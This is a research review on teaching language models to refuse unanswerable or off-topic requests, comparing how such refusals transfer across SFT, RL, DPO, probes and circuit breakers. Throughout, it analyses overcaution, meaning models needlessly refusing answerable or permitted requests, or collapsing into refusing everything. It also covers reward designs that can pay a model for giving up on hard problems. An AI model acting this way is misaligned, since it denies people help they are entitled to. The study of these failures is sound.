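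Refusals of unanswerable questions look far more impressive. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on three sets of these questions. Those in FalseQA contradict common sense ("List the reason why mice can catch cats"), those in NEC are about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called Leogoteo, and the third set is the unanswerable part of SelfAware. R-Tuning's refusal examples were ordinary questions that the models had got wrong, so the test questions called for refusal for a reason that was not in the training. The R-Tuning models refused between 87.32% and 99.18% of the questions. Models with ordinary fine-tuning refused between 0.96% and 34.79%, even though their prompt allowed them to refuse.

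But this test contains only questions that the models should refuse. The researchers left out SelfAware's answerable questions, so these figures don't show whether the models would have refused those too. The models might also have refused just because the wording was unfamiliar. On MMLU, the pre-trained models had much more trouble predicting the text of questions they got wrong than the text of questions they got right. A model that learned to refuse questions with surprising text would refuse one about a Leogoteo because the word is unfamiliar.

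The replacement variant's results on ParaRel make a fairer check possible. Zhang and colleagues report how many questions each model answered, and how accurate the pre-trained model had been on those questions and on the whole set. Out of 100 questions on unseen subjects, the pre-trained 13B model answered 34.5 correctly. After refusal training it answered 30.2 of the 100, and the pre-trained model had been right on 69.0% of those, or 20.8 questions. It therefore refused the other 13.7 questions that it had known, which is 40% of them. The same calculation for each model gives:

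| Model | Subjects | Unknown questions refused | Known questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | seen in training | 80% | 12% |
| 7B | seen in training | 80% | 16% |
| 13B | seen in training | 84% | 17% |
| 3B | unseen | 69% | 37% |
| 7B | unseen | 84% | 49% |
| 13B | unseen | 86% | 40% |

On unseen subjects, all three models still refused unknown questions much more often than known ones, so some of the ability transferred. The two larger models refused slightly more of the unknown questions than they did on familiar subjects. But all three also refused known questions two to three times as often as they did on familiar subjects, and a test made up only of unanswerable questions can't detect that increase.

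The replacement variant refused 97.7% to 99.9% of the questions in the three unanswerable sets. After training on MMLU, the 3B version also refused 97.6% of the exam questions on unseen subjects. These refusals were reasonable, since the pre-trained model had scored no better than chance on those questions, but they show that a high refusal rate alone establishes little.

### Recognising problems with no solution

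Unanswerable mathematics problems give the skill view better evidence, because a model has to follow a problem to notice that it has no solution. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, created a dataset of such problems called Synthetic Unanswerable Math. They started with about 40,000 problems, mostly from competitions, and had o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, make some of them unsolvable in one of five ways:

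- It deletes a necessary fact, such as the length of a sponsored race in which the donation depends on the distance.
- It makes a fact vague, so that someone with 20 white pebbles now has "more than 20".
- It adds an impossible condition, such as a machine that produces 30 cans every 0 minutes.
- It asks about something that isn't in the problem. Three children share some marbles, and the question is how many a fourth child has.
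- It removes the question itself.

The instructions forbid words such as "unknown" and "missing", which would reveal that the problem is unanswerable. The model must also try to solve each altered problem, and alter the problem again if it succeeds. It may decline to alter unsuitable problems.

Two of the researchers checked 300 random samples from o3-mini and GPT-4o, and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's alterations valid, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the 13% of o3-mini's problems that failed the check presumably still have solutions and are therefore mislabeled.

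Song and colleagues used these problems to study how RL affects refusals. Ordinary RL for mathematics uses only problems with solutions and rewards only correct answers. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8% of the unanswerable word problems in UMWP, a human-labelled set, down from 30%. All four models studied refused less after ordinary RL, even though every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

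Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found a related weakness in newer models. They compared six reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with instruction-tuned versions from the same families. Relative to how well they answered, the reasoning models were much worse at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this to reasoning training, but the two versions of a model can differ in other ways. Song and colleagues' comparison of the same model before and after RL is therefore more direct evidence.

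To restore refusals, Song and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unsolvable ones. On the unsolvable problems, the exact reply "I don't know" earned 1 and anything else earned 0. On solvable problems, a correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0.

Suppose the model puts the chance that a problem is unsolvable at q, and would solve it with probability p if it had a solution. Refusing earns q on average, and answering earns (1 − q)p, so refusing is better when

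q > p / (1 + p)

If the model is certain to solve any solvable version of the problem, it should refuse only when q, the probability that the problem is unsolvable, is above one half. If it would solve a solvable version only one time in ten, the threshold falls to 9%. Because a tenth of the training problems are unsolvable, a model with no idea which ones could still gain by refusing the hardest. The rule therefore rewards recognising an unsolvable problem, but it can also reward giving up on a difficult one.

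The table compares models trained with ordinary RL and models trained on the mixed data. For UMWP, SelfAware and the study's own test set, it shows refusal rates on unanswerable questions. For GSM8K (school-level word problems) and AMC23 (40 competition problems), it shows accuracy on solvable ones.

| Model | UMWP refused | SelfAware refused | Own test refused | GSM8K correct | AMC23 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
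| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

Within mathematics, this is good evidence of a skill. Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems in UMWP and still solved 88% of the solvable ones in GSM8K, so it can't have refused more than 12% of those. The model must have used some difference between the two sets. A quirk of o3-mini's writing is unlikely to explain the result, since o3-mini produced the unsolvable training problems but people labeled UMWP. The test is not fully independent, though, because Song and colleagues based their five kinds of alteration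 on the work that introduced UMWP.

They go further and claim that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge rather than learning "surface-level heuristics". They base this on SelfAware, where Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94% although all its training problems were mathematical. As in *R-Tuning*, they used only the unanswerable questions from SelfAware. All five of their tests with answerable questions are mathematical, so the results can't distinguish a model that understands what nobody can know from one that solves mathematics problems and refuses every other question.

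Liang and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they report refusals of both answerable and unanswerable questions on Abstain-QA, one of the two benchmarks they kept out of training. After RL that included the unsolvable mathematics problems, their model refused about ten percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than before training. Its refusals of answerable questions rose much less, from 15.3% to 16.8%, so the model improved by a small but real amount at telling the two apart. Before RL, it had also trained on examples from reading comprehension, medicine and other fields, so the result isn't evidence of transfer from mathematics alone.

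The instruction that permits "I don't know" can't by itself explain the improvement, because models trained with ordinary RL had the same instruction and almost never refused. But the 94% result may not hold without it. Users don't normally end their questions with permission to refuse, and in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing a similar instruction eliminated correct refusals.

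Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly learned to refuse when a tenth of its training problems were unsolvable. With 30%, its average refusal rate on the unanswerable tests reached about 90%, so its size didn't prevent it from learning. But larger shares considerably reduced some models' accuracy on solvable problems. When half the training problems were unsolvable, average accuracy fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for the Llama model. Liang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they trained a version of their model without unanswerable questions. It refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions in their main test, but it answered 67.5% of the answerable ones correctly, about ten points more than the full model.

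Reasoning models' chains of thought offer some evidence that training brings out an ability the model already has. Tsvilodub and colleagues marked the sentences about missing information and found that the models identified the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but often carried on and answered anyway. The researchers then used RL to penalise reasoning that continued after the model had settled whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the chains of thought became 44% shorter, while the models remained able to answer solvable questions. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the results are stronger evidence that training brings out the ability than that the ability transfers.

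### Staying on topic in a new job

For off-task requests, transfer would mean that a model trained to stay on topic in some jobs also stays on topic in a job it wasn't trained on. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) tested this in *CantTalkAboutThis* with 1,080 synthetic conversations. They chose nine fields, including health, travel and banking, and had GPT-4 Turbo invent 60 situations in each, such as helping a user book a flight. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a detailed system prompt for each situation, and a model then wrote two conversations that followed the prompt.

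Next, a model added five off-topic user messages, called "distractors", to each conversation. For example, after the assistant confirms a flight, the user asks how to get a pilot's licence. The target reply to every distractor is a fixed apology saying that the assistant can only answer questions related to the scenario. The conversations also contain many messages that the assistant should answer, so the model being trained can't decide when to refuse from the system prompt alone.

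Sreedhar and colleagues made one version of the data with GPT-4 Turbo and another with Mixtral, an open model, and fine-tuned NVIDIA's own 43-billion-parameter model on each. They left banking and travel out of training and tested on banking. Because synthetic distractors tend to be simple, they also asked two experts to write five new distractors for each of 20 banking conversations. The refusal rates below are calculated from the recall figures in the study. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the synthetic test.

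| Model | Off-topic refused, synthetic | On-topic refused, synthetic | Off-topic refused, human | On-topic refused, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43B before this training | 22.9% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 43B, GPT-4 Turbo data | 99.2% | 0.2% | 74.7% | 0.5% |
| 43B, Mixtral data | 99.8% | 2.5% | 94.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0% | 1.5% | 52.5% | 0.3% |

This is the most convincing result of the three studies, because it covers both requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, in a field it hadn't trained on. After training on the GPT-4 Turbo data, the model refused 74.7% of the human-written distractors, up from 10.1%, and hardly ever refused an on-topic message. With the Mixtral data, it refused even more distractors, but also more messages that it should have answered. Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, refused 81% of the human-written distractors and 0.5% of the on-topic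 messages after training on the Mixtral data.

The training also remained effective later in a conversation. When the researchers inserted distractors at different points in 20 test conversations, the original 43B model went along with 22% of the distractors at the first turn and 86% at the ninth. After training, the figures were 0% and 2%.

The drop from 99.2% on synthetic distractors to 74.7% on human ones shows that the skill was less general than the synthetic test suggested. Most synthetic distractors left the main topic altogether, while those written by experts also broke rules about how the conversation should proceed or what tone the assistant should use. In a conversation about closing a bank account, an expert asked how many transactions were pending, which is much harder to tell from a legitimate request. The low over-refusal rates may be underestimates, because a model still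 wrote the on-topic messages in the human test and nobody wrote permitted requests that merely looked off-topic.

The test prompt also tells the model not to answer unrelated questions and gives it a sentence for declining them. The untrained models had the same instruction and mostly ignored it, so the training made a difference. But it may have improved only the model's ability to apply a rule in its prompt. That could be all a developer needs for an assistant with a fixed system prompt. The test doesn't show whether the model would infer the limits of its job without an explicit instruction.

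Sreedhar and colleagues also found gains outside conversation. On RuLES, which tests whether a model follows rules in games and computer-security scenarios, training raised the 43B model's score from 0.50 to 0.69. On ToxicChat, where the model had to classify messages as toxic or harmless, it caught 76% of the toxic ones, up from 60%. The share of its flags that were correct also rose slightly, from 39% to 42%, so it wasn't just flagging more messages at random.

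These tasks are very different from the training task, so a model that had only memorised off-topic phrases wouldn't be expected to improve on them. But better rule-following could explain both gains, since the rules are in the prompt in each test. The researchers also added the conversations to the training data of a 15-billion-parameter model, and its score on a general test of helpfulness rose from 7.26 to 7.42 out of 10, with most of the gain in its replies to follow-up questions. That test doesn't involve refusing anything, so at least part of what transferred was closer attention to instructions.

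## The case that models learn the cues of their training set

If refusal training mainly teaches a model to follow the instructions in its prompt, the model may stop refusing when those instructions are missing. The same risk applies to any other cue that separated refusals from answers in training. A model that relies on such a cue will answer unanswerable questions when the cue is absent and refuse answerable ones when it is present.

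Suppose the dishwasher manufacturer takes its answerable training questions from customers' emails, which all open with a greeting, and has an employee write the unanswerable ones, which don't. Let s be 1 if a question is unanswerable and 0 if it isn't, and let c be 1 if the greeting is missing and 0 if it's there. A very simple model of refusal would be

log-odds of refusing = −4 + as + bc

In the training set, s and c are always equal, so the loss depends only on the sum a + b. If the sum is 8, the model refuses 98% of the unanswerable training questions and 2% of the answerable ones, however the 8 is divided between a and b.

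The division matters when a customer writes "Hi, which part do I replace for this error code?" but forgets to give the code. A model with a = 8 refuses 98% of such questions, a model with a = 4 refuses half, and a model with a = 1 refuses only 5%. The model with a = 1 would also refuse 95% of answerable questions that lack a greeting. We can't distinguish these models by testing them on new questions from the same two sources, so the evidence has to come from tests in which the likely cues are missing. Reliance on a cue is also a matter of degree, and a model can rely heavily on one and still show some transfer.

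### Early tests outside the training data

Systems trained to abstain using SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions were written by people, did badly on an early test of this sort. In *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller language model than today's chatbots, on that dataset, then asked it where and when various events happened, giving it one sentence to read each time. Some unanswerable questions were meant to be hard, such as where John married, given only the sentence "John was born in New York", which contains a place that could pass for an answer. Others should have been easy, such as when John was born, because the sentence contains no date.

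The model abstained on 78.4% of SQuAD 2.0's own unanswerable questions, but on only 20.8% of the hard new ones and 28.5% of the easy new ones. Its F1 on answerable questions also fell, from 83.5 to 62.4, so unfamiliar material explains some of the drop, but abstention fell far more. One possible reason is that many of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions have a false premise or an odd combination of names. A model that had learned to rely on flaws in the question would have no cue to abstain when asked when John was born, even if the passage didn't give the date.

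Sulem and colleagues got better results by first training BERT on MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. After further training on SQuAD 2.0, the model abstained on 75.6% of the easy questions and 46.4% of the hard ones. A second version, first trained only to tell contradictions from everything else, abstained on 47.2% and 26.0%. The second version scored slightly higher on SQuAD 2.0, at 82.6 against 81.9, but the difference wasn't significant. A developer who chose between them by SQuAD 2.0 score would have picked the version that abstained much less on the easy and hard questions.

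The earlier *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studies unknown questions and tests whether a system can predict its own mistakes on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained BERT on the original SQuAD, in which every question has an answer, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. The system abstained whenever the probability of its best answer fell below a threshold. With the threshold set so that 80% of its answers were correct, it answered only 48.2% of the test questions. If it had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 74.9% at the same accuracy. It fell short largely because it was too confident on the unfamiliar questions.

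Kamath and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict the system's mistakes from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. With this classifier, the system could answer 53.7% of the test questions at the same accuracy, or 56.1% if half the classifier's training examples came from an outside dataset. The outside dataset was never the one used in the test, so the classifier learned something that transferred, but its ranking was still far from perfect.

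Researchers often cite *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) on refusal tuning of larger language models. The paper trains models to give an abstention message for questions they had answered wrongly, and warns that such training "might struggle to generalize across knowledge domains and contexts". Its main comparison doesn't test this warning, because it tunes and tests models on the same dataset. By September 2026, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had cited the paper for the claim, without the "might", that instruction tuning struggles to carry abstention across domains.

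Feng and colleagues directly observed a different failure. On Knowledge Crosswords, a set of puzzles that require several linked facts, the tuned model abstained on every question. The puzzles were so hard that most of the training targets were abstentions, so the model could do well in training without distinguishing between questions.

### A test with questions about dates

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide much more direct evidence about current language models in *When Silence Is Golden*. They trained models on TimeQA, a set of over 20,000 questions about facts that change over time, each with a long document to consult. For example, Pierre Fabre is the correct answer when the question is who was married to Anna Karina from 1968 to 1974. The question has no answer when the dates are changed to 1966 to 1967, but GPT-4o still named Fabre. TimeQA has an Easy subset, which mostly uses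 explicit dates, and a Hard subset, which uses vaguer expressions such as "early 1980s".

For SFT, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on the questions and documents. The target for an unanswerable question was "No Answer". For RL, they first fine-tuned the 1.5B model on worked solutions from OpenAI's o1, keeping only those that reached the right answer (2,119 for Easy and 1,045 for Hard). They then trained it with GRPO, which compares several replies to the same question.

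A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point. A correct answer to an answerable question earned up to 2 points, one for matching the reference answer exactly and up to one for sharing its wording. Needless refusals and answers to unanswerable questions earned no points. Any reply in the right format earned another 0.5 points.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the models on questions unrelated to time. They took 3,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0 and adapted two multiple-choice sets, MMLU and HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text). They deleted the correct option from 12% of the multiple-choice questions, so that the model should abstain. They deleted a wrong option from the rest, so that every multiple-choice question had three options.

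The table shows refusal rates, calculated from their counts, for models trained on Easy. Each cell gives the share of unanswerable questions refused, then the share of answerable questions refused.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 82.7% / 71.3% | 7.5% / 5.9% | 15.0% / 15.2% |
| 1.5B, SFT | 68.7% / 45.3% | 11.7% / 7.6% | 17.9% / 9.1% |
| 1.5B, RL | 0.7% / 0.3% | 3.3% / 0.1% | 2.1% / 0.1% |
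| 7B, before training | 12.6% / 1.3% | 7.1% / 3.4% | 2.9% / 2.5% |
| 7B, SFT | 69.4% / 22.5% | 17.4% / 5.2% | 13.8% / 7.6% |

The RL results are the best evidence for the cue view. After RL on TimeQA-Easy, the model refused 38% of the unanswerable questions in that dataset and 9% of the answerable ones, so it had partly learned to tell them apart. But it refused almost nothing on SQuAD 2.0, where it had refused most of the unanswerable questions before training. One SQuAD 2.0 question asks which country no longer uses the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol of pharmacy. The passage says only that the symbol is common in the Netherlands, and the model answered "Netherlands". Training on TimeQA-Hard had a similar effect, and the model correctly refused only one of the 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions.

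SFT transferred better than these results might suggest. The 1.5B model's correct refusals on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 1,266 to 1,052 after SFT on Easy, although Zhou and colleagues describe a consistent increase. But its needless refusals fell more, from 1,047 to 665, so it had become better at choosing which questions to refuse. The gap between the rates of correct and needless refusals widened for both models on all three datasets. For the 7B model on SQuAD 2.0, it grew from 11 percentage points to 47, which is a lot of transfer for a model trained only on questions about dates.

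Most of this transfer was to SQuAD 2.0, which, like TimeQA, tests whether a model can tell if a passage contains the answer. On the multiple-choice sets, even the 7B model answered more than four-fifths of the questions it should have refused. SFT on Hard transferred less well. The 7B model still refused 67% of the unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions and 24% of the answerable ones, but it barely improved on HellaSwag, and the 1.5B model's correct refusals fell on all three datasets. Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to transfer to new domains. This fits the RL results and the multiple-choice tests, but it is too pessimistic about how the SFT models did on SQuAD 2.0.

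They also tested transfer between the two subsets, scoring how often a reply exactly matched the reference. After RL on Hard, the 1.5B model matched 27.9% of the references on Easy, compared with 42.7% after RL on Easy itself. In the other direction, training on Easy gave 29.8% on Hard, compared with 35.8% after training on Hard with the usual reward. A lower score for training on Hard, 26.7%, comes from a version rewarded only for overlap in wording. After SFT, all the exact-match scores were below 4%, so differences between them mean little. The measure also mixes answers and abstentions, and most of the questions are answerable, so it can't show how well abstention transferred.

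### What the reward encouraged

The RL model may have stopped refusing elsewhere partly because its training paid so well for answers. A correct answer earned up to twice as much as a correct refusal, whereas the two earned the same in the training on unsolvable mathematics problems by Song, Shi and Zhao. Let q again be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and p the probability that the model would answer it exactly right if it had an answer. Leaving out partial credit and the points for format, refusing is now better when

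q > 2p / (1 + 2p)

A model that is certain to answer correctly if an answer exists should therefore refuse only when q is above two thirds. In the mathematics training, the threshold was one half. After the mathematics training, Qwen2.5-7B refused nearly all of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so RL doesn't always confine refusals to the training subject. The two studies differ in model size, subject and reward, and it isn't clear which difference matters most.

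Only 12.4% of the questions in the TimeQA-Easy training set were unanswerable. By the same formula, a model that couldn't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones would score better by answering everything if it got at least 7% of the answerable ones right. When Zhou and colleagues raised the unanswerable share to 50%, the break-even point rose to 50%, and the 1.5B model learned to refuse all 2,866 test questions. Partial credit lowers the true break-even point, but refusal would still be the quickest way to score for a model that starts out answering badly.

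Feng and colleagues saw the same collapse on Knowledge Crosswords. In both cases, the easiest rule to learn ignored the question. The training didn't require a better rule, so these results don't show that the model was unable to learn one.

### Removing the instruction

The RL prompt in Zhou and colleagues' study tells the model to print "No Answer" if a question has no correct answer, and most experiments on refusal include a similar instruction. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and half didn't. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They concluded that the ability to refuse was tightly coupled to the instruction and hadn't become a general reasoning skill.

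What this result shows depends on what the model learned from the half of the training prompts without the instruction, and the researchers say only that the instruction was missing. If training rewarded the model for always attempting an answer there, it learned to refuse when told to and to answer otherwise. The zero would then show that the training worked, though not as a developer would want. If that half contained only answerable questions, the model never practised on an unanswerable question without the instruction, and the test does show a failure to transfer. The failure looks worst if that half also contained unanswerable questions and rewarded refusing them, because the model would have failed at what it had practised.

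Even that last case could have an ordinary explanation. In the study's main experiments on short answers, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. If the same rule applied here, training would have encouraged a refusal whenever the other replies in its group were wrong. But RL can only reward replies that the model produces, and the model learns nothing from a group made up entirely of wrong answers. Qwen3-4B, one of the study's two models, refused only 5.5% of unanswerable mathematics problems before training. A model that refused even less often without the instruction would have had almost no refusals to learn from. SFT avoids this problem because it supplies the refusal as the target.

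The result also doesn't show how the model chooses which questions to refuse when the instruction is present. A prompt that asks for "I don't know" on unanswerable questions can also come before an answerable one, so the instruction alone doesn't identify which to refuse. In the main experiments, the other model, MiMo-7B, went from refusing 41% of unanswerable mathematics problems to 84%, while its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 49% to 65%, so it can't have been refusing everything. The instruction may turn refusing on, while the model relies on a skill or another cue to pick the questions.

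The same study also has some evidence of transfer. The researchers taught the models to refuse on short-answer questions, and human evaluators found that the trained Qwen3-4B also refused about 30% of questions in FactScore, a test that calls for long answers, while MiMo-7B refused about 20%. But training also included long-answer questions, and the study's accuracy measure counts a long reply that makes no claims as correct. If the reward treated such replies the same way, training may have encouraged these refusals directly.

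### Small models and narrow training sets

Defenders of the skill view can reasonably object that most of these failures come from small models. Zhou and colleagues used RL only on models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and BERT is smaller still. SFT helped the larger model more, widening the gap between its two refusal rates on SQuAD 2.0 by 36 percentage points, compared with 12 for the 1.5B model. This suggests that size matters but doesn't establish it, because the comparison covers only two sizes from one family, and the two models started from very different refusal rates. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a much larger model would fail in the same way as the 1.5B one.

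The training sets were also narrow. A model can do well on TimeQA by checking whether the document covers the dates in the question. This is a real skill rather than a superficial cue, but it doesn't help the model notice that all three continuations of a story are implausible. So a model could fail on HellaSwag without having learned anything as crude as a response to greetings.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced 2.5% of the replies in a fine-tuning set with refusals and tested four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They chose the examples by estimating how strongly each one affected the model's tendency to refuse two kinds of question, those with no known answer and those with a false premise. Refusals increased most for these two kinds, and much less for subjective questions and questions that lacked context. When the researchers picked the examples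 at random, refusals increased more broadly across the other kinds. Luo and colleagues consider the narrow effect an advantage because it means the model hasn't become more inclined to refuse in general. A developer who wants refusals to extend to new kinds of question would consider it a drawback.

But blaming narrow training also weakens the skill view. If models need many kinds of refusal examples before they refuse sensibly on a new kind, then a few thousand examples of one kind aren't enough to bring out a general ability.

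Dependence on an instruction is less of a problem, at least for a developer who controls the system prompt. *Enhancing Reliability* recommends putting an explicit instruction there, such as telling the model to say so if it doesn't know the answer. The dishwasher manufacturer can include this instruction in every conversation and test the assistant with that exact prompt, so the model's behavior without it may never matter. That behavior matters more to a company that releases a model for others to build on, because some of them will write system prompts without the instruction. The manufacturer still faces some risk, since customers can add their own instructions, like the false system prompts that Yunis and colleagues tried.

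## The case that the variety of refusal examples decides the result

A third view accepts most of the evidence for the other two and holds that the result depends on how much of the range of unwanted requests the refusal examples cover. A model trained on CantTalkAboutThis refused off-topic messages in a field it hadn't trained on, while a model trained with RL on TimeQA refused almost nothing outside questions about dates. On this view, we can't infer from either result what refusal training does in general, because CantTalkAboutThis had off-topic messages for hundreds of situations in seven fields, while TimeQA had one kind of unanswerable question.

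The dishwasher questions with and without a greeting illustrate why variety could help. None of the unanswerable training questions had a greeting, so only the sum a + b affected the loss. Suppose the manufacturer adds unanswerable questions from customers' emails, which have greetings. A model with a = 4 and b = 4 refuses only half of these, and raising b doesn't help because they have a greeting. Training therefore has to raise a, the weight on whether the question can be answered.

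Real requests differ in far more ways than this, and a new kind of refusal example weakens only the cues it lacks. The model could also learn a separate cue for each kind, then refuse the kinds it knows and answer everything else. That would still fit the third view, which doesn't require the model to learn a general idea of what to refuse. A developer might not mind, as long as the training set covered most of what users ask.

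### A precedent from anomaly detection

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested a similar idea on classifiers, such as one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. If such a classifier receives a sentence from an encyclopedia, it still has to pick a label, and may pick one with high confidence. A developer can flag inputs whose highest class probability is low, but this misses inputs on which the classifier is wrongly confident.

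Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about inputs that don't belong. The researchers add unrelated texts, called outliers, to the training data, and the target for each is an equal probability for every class. With k classes, the loss is

L = −log P(y | x) − (λ/k) Σ log P(c | x′), summed over the classes c

where x is an ordinary text with label y, x′ is an outlier, and λ sets how much the outliers count. For a classifier with two classes and λ = 1, an outlier with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 adds 2.31 to the loss. An even split adds 0.69, the lowest possible amount.

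Hendrycks and colleagues trained three text classifiers this way, using Wikipedia sentences as the outliers, and found that they became better at detecting outliers from other sources. With each detector's threshold set to catch 90% of the test outliers, the share of ordinary texts flagged by mistake fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8% for questions sorted by type, and from 74.9% to 27.3% for film reviews.

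In an experiment with images, the researchers made outliers by adding noise to ordinary pictures. The classifier quickly memorised the pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new outliers. They concluded that outliers should be real and diverse, but they mention this failed attempt only briefly and give no figures.

The comparison with refusal training is imperfect. An encyclopedia sentence is unlike anything in the film reviews, but a wedding poem resembles thousands of poems in a language model's training data. The request is unwanted only because it falls outside the assistant's job. The model also has to answer the permitted requests well, not just sort them.

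### Ten kinds of request

Yunis and colleagues, whose study of scoping supplied several earlier examples, tested the effect of variety on language models. They took tasks from a public collection and grouped them into seven kinds: sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, summarisation, text completion, story writing, dialogue writing and program execution (working out the result of a described function). They added question answering, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and Alpaca, a set of general requests such as one for a lunch recipe.

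In each experiment, the researchers permitted some kinds of request, used others as refusal examples and kept the rest for testing. They usually used 2,048 permitted prompts and 2,048 refusal examples, each divided evenly among the kinds in that set. They then tested the model on 256 new prompts of each kind.

They compared five methods. The simplest uses only the system prompt, which names the permitted tasks and tells the model to refuse with the sentence "I cannot answer that." The other four keep that prompt and add training. One of these, SFT, gives equal weight to the losses on permitted requests and refusal examples.

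Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt. For an off-task prompt, the refusal sentence is the preferred reply and the correct answer is the rejected one. For a permitted prompt it is the other way round. If y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ the rejected one and P₀ the model before training, the standard loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x)) − log(P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x))])

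where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β controls how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the model learns from a direct contrast between refusing and answering. SFT never presents the answer that the model should have withheld.

The fourth method trains a probe to screen requests without changing the model. The researchers average the model's activations over the prompt at each layer, join the averages into one vector, and train a small neural network to classify the request as permitted or off-task from that vector. If the probe accepts a request, the model answers it.

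The last method, circuit breakers, comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, who designed it to interrupt harmful outputs. It changes the model's activations instead of teaching it to write a refusal. Let h be the activations for a prompt at a chosen layer before training, and h′ the activations after it. The two losses are

- for a permitted prompt, ‖h − h′‖², which is zero when the activations haven't changed
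- for an off-task prompt, max(0, cos(h, h′)), which is 1 when the activations point in their original direction and 0 when they are at right angles to it or beyond

Pushing the activations this far from their usual direction ruins the reply. The model often repeats one token over and over, and Yunis and colleagues count this repetition as a refusal. A customer who asked the dishwasher assistant for a poem might therefore get nonsense, unless the manufacturer detected it and showed a polite message instead.

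### Two kinds of refusal example, or six

In one experiment, Yunis and colleagues permitted the six language tasks and took all the refusal examples from program execution and school mathematics. In another, they swapped the two sets. Of the ten kinds, only question answering and Alpaca were unseen in both experiments. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. Each cell gives the refusal rates for permitted requests, seen off-task kinds and unseen off-task kinds, in that order.

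| Method | Two kinds of refusal example | Six kinds of refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% / 70% / 42% | 16% / 33% / 28% |
| SFT | 1% / 95% / 28% | 0% / 99% / 52% |
| DPO | 1% / 100% / 54% | 1% / 100% / 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% / 100% / 79% | 16% / 100% / 96% |
| SFT, then circuit breakers | 7% / 100% / 54% | 26% / 100% / 64% |
| Probe | 19% / 100% / 91% | 4% / 100% / 93% |

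After SFT with two kinds of refusal example, the model refused 95% of new requests of those kinds but only 28% of requests of unseen kinds. With the system prompt alone, it had refused 42% of the unseen kinds, so narrow refusal training made it more willing to attempt unfamiliar tasks. It also got better at the permitted tasks, where a score combining accuracy with overlap in wording rose from 0.25 to 0.46. It may have learned to attempt everything that didn't look like a program or a maths problem.

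The probe refused 91% of the unseen kinds, but also 19% of the permitted requests. Suppose that, at these rates, 10,000 requests arrive, of which 500 are off-task and of unseen kinds. The SFT model would answer 360 of the 500, while the probe would let 45 through. Of the 9,500 permitted requests, the SFT model would refuse 95 and the probe would refuse 1,805. Compared with the SFT model, the probe would prevent 315 unwanted answers but add 1,710 needless refusals, or more than five for each answer prevented.

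If refusing a valid request and answering an off-task one do equal harm, the probe is the better choice only when off-task requests make up more than about 22% of the total. Few shops would turn away nearly a fifth of their customers just to stop the assistant from sometimes writing a poem, but doing so could be worthwhile if an unwanted answer could get the owner sued.

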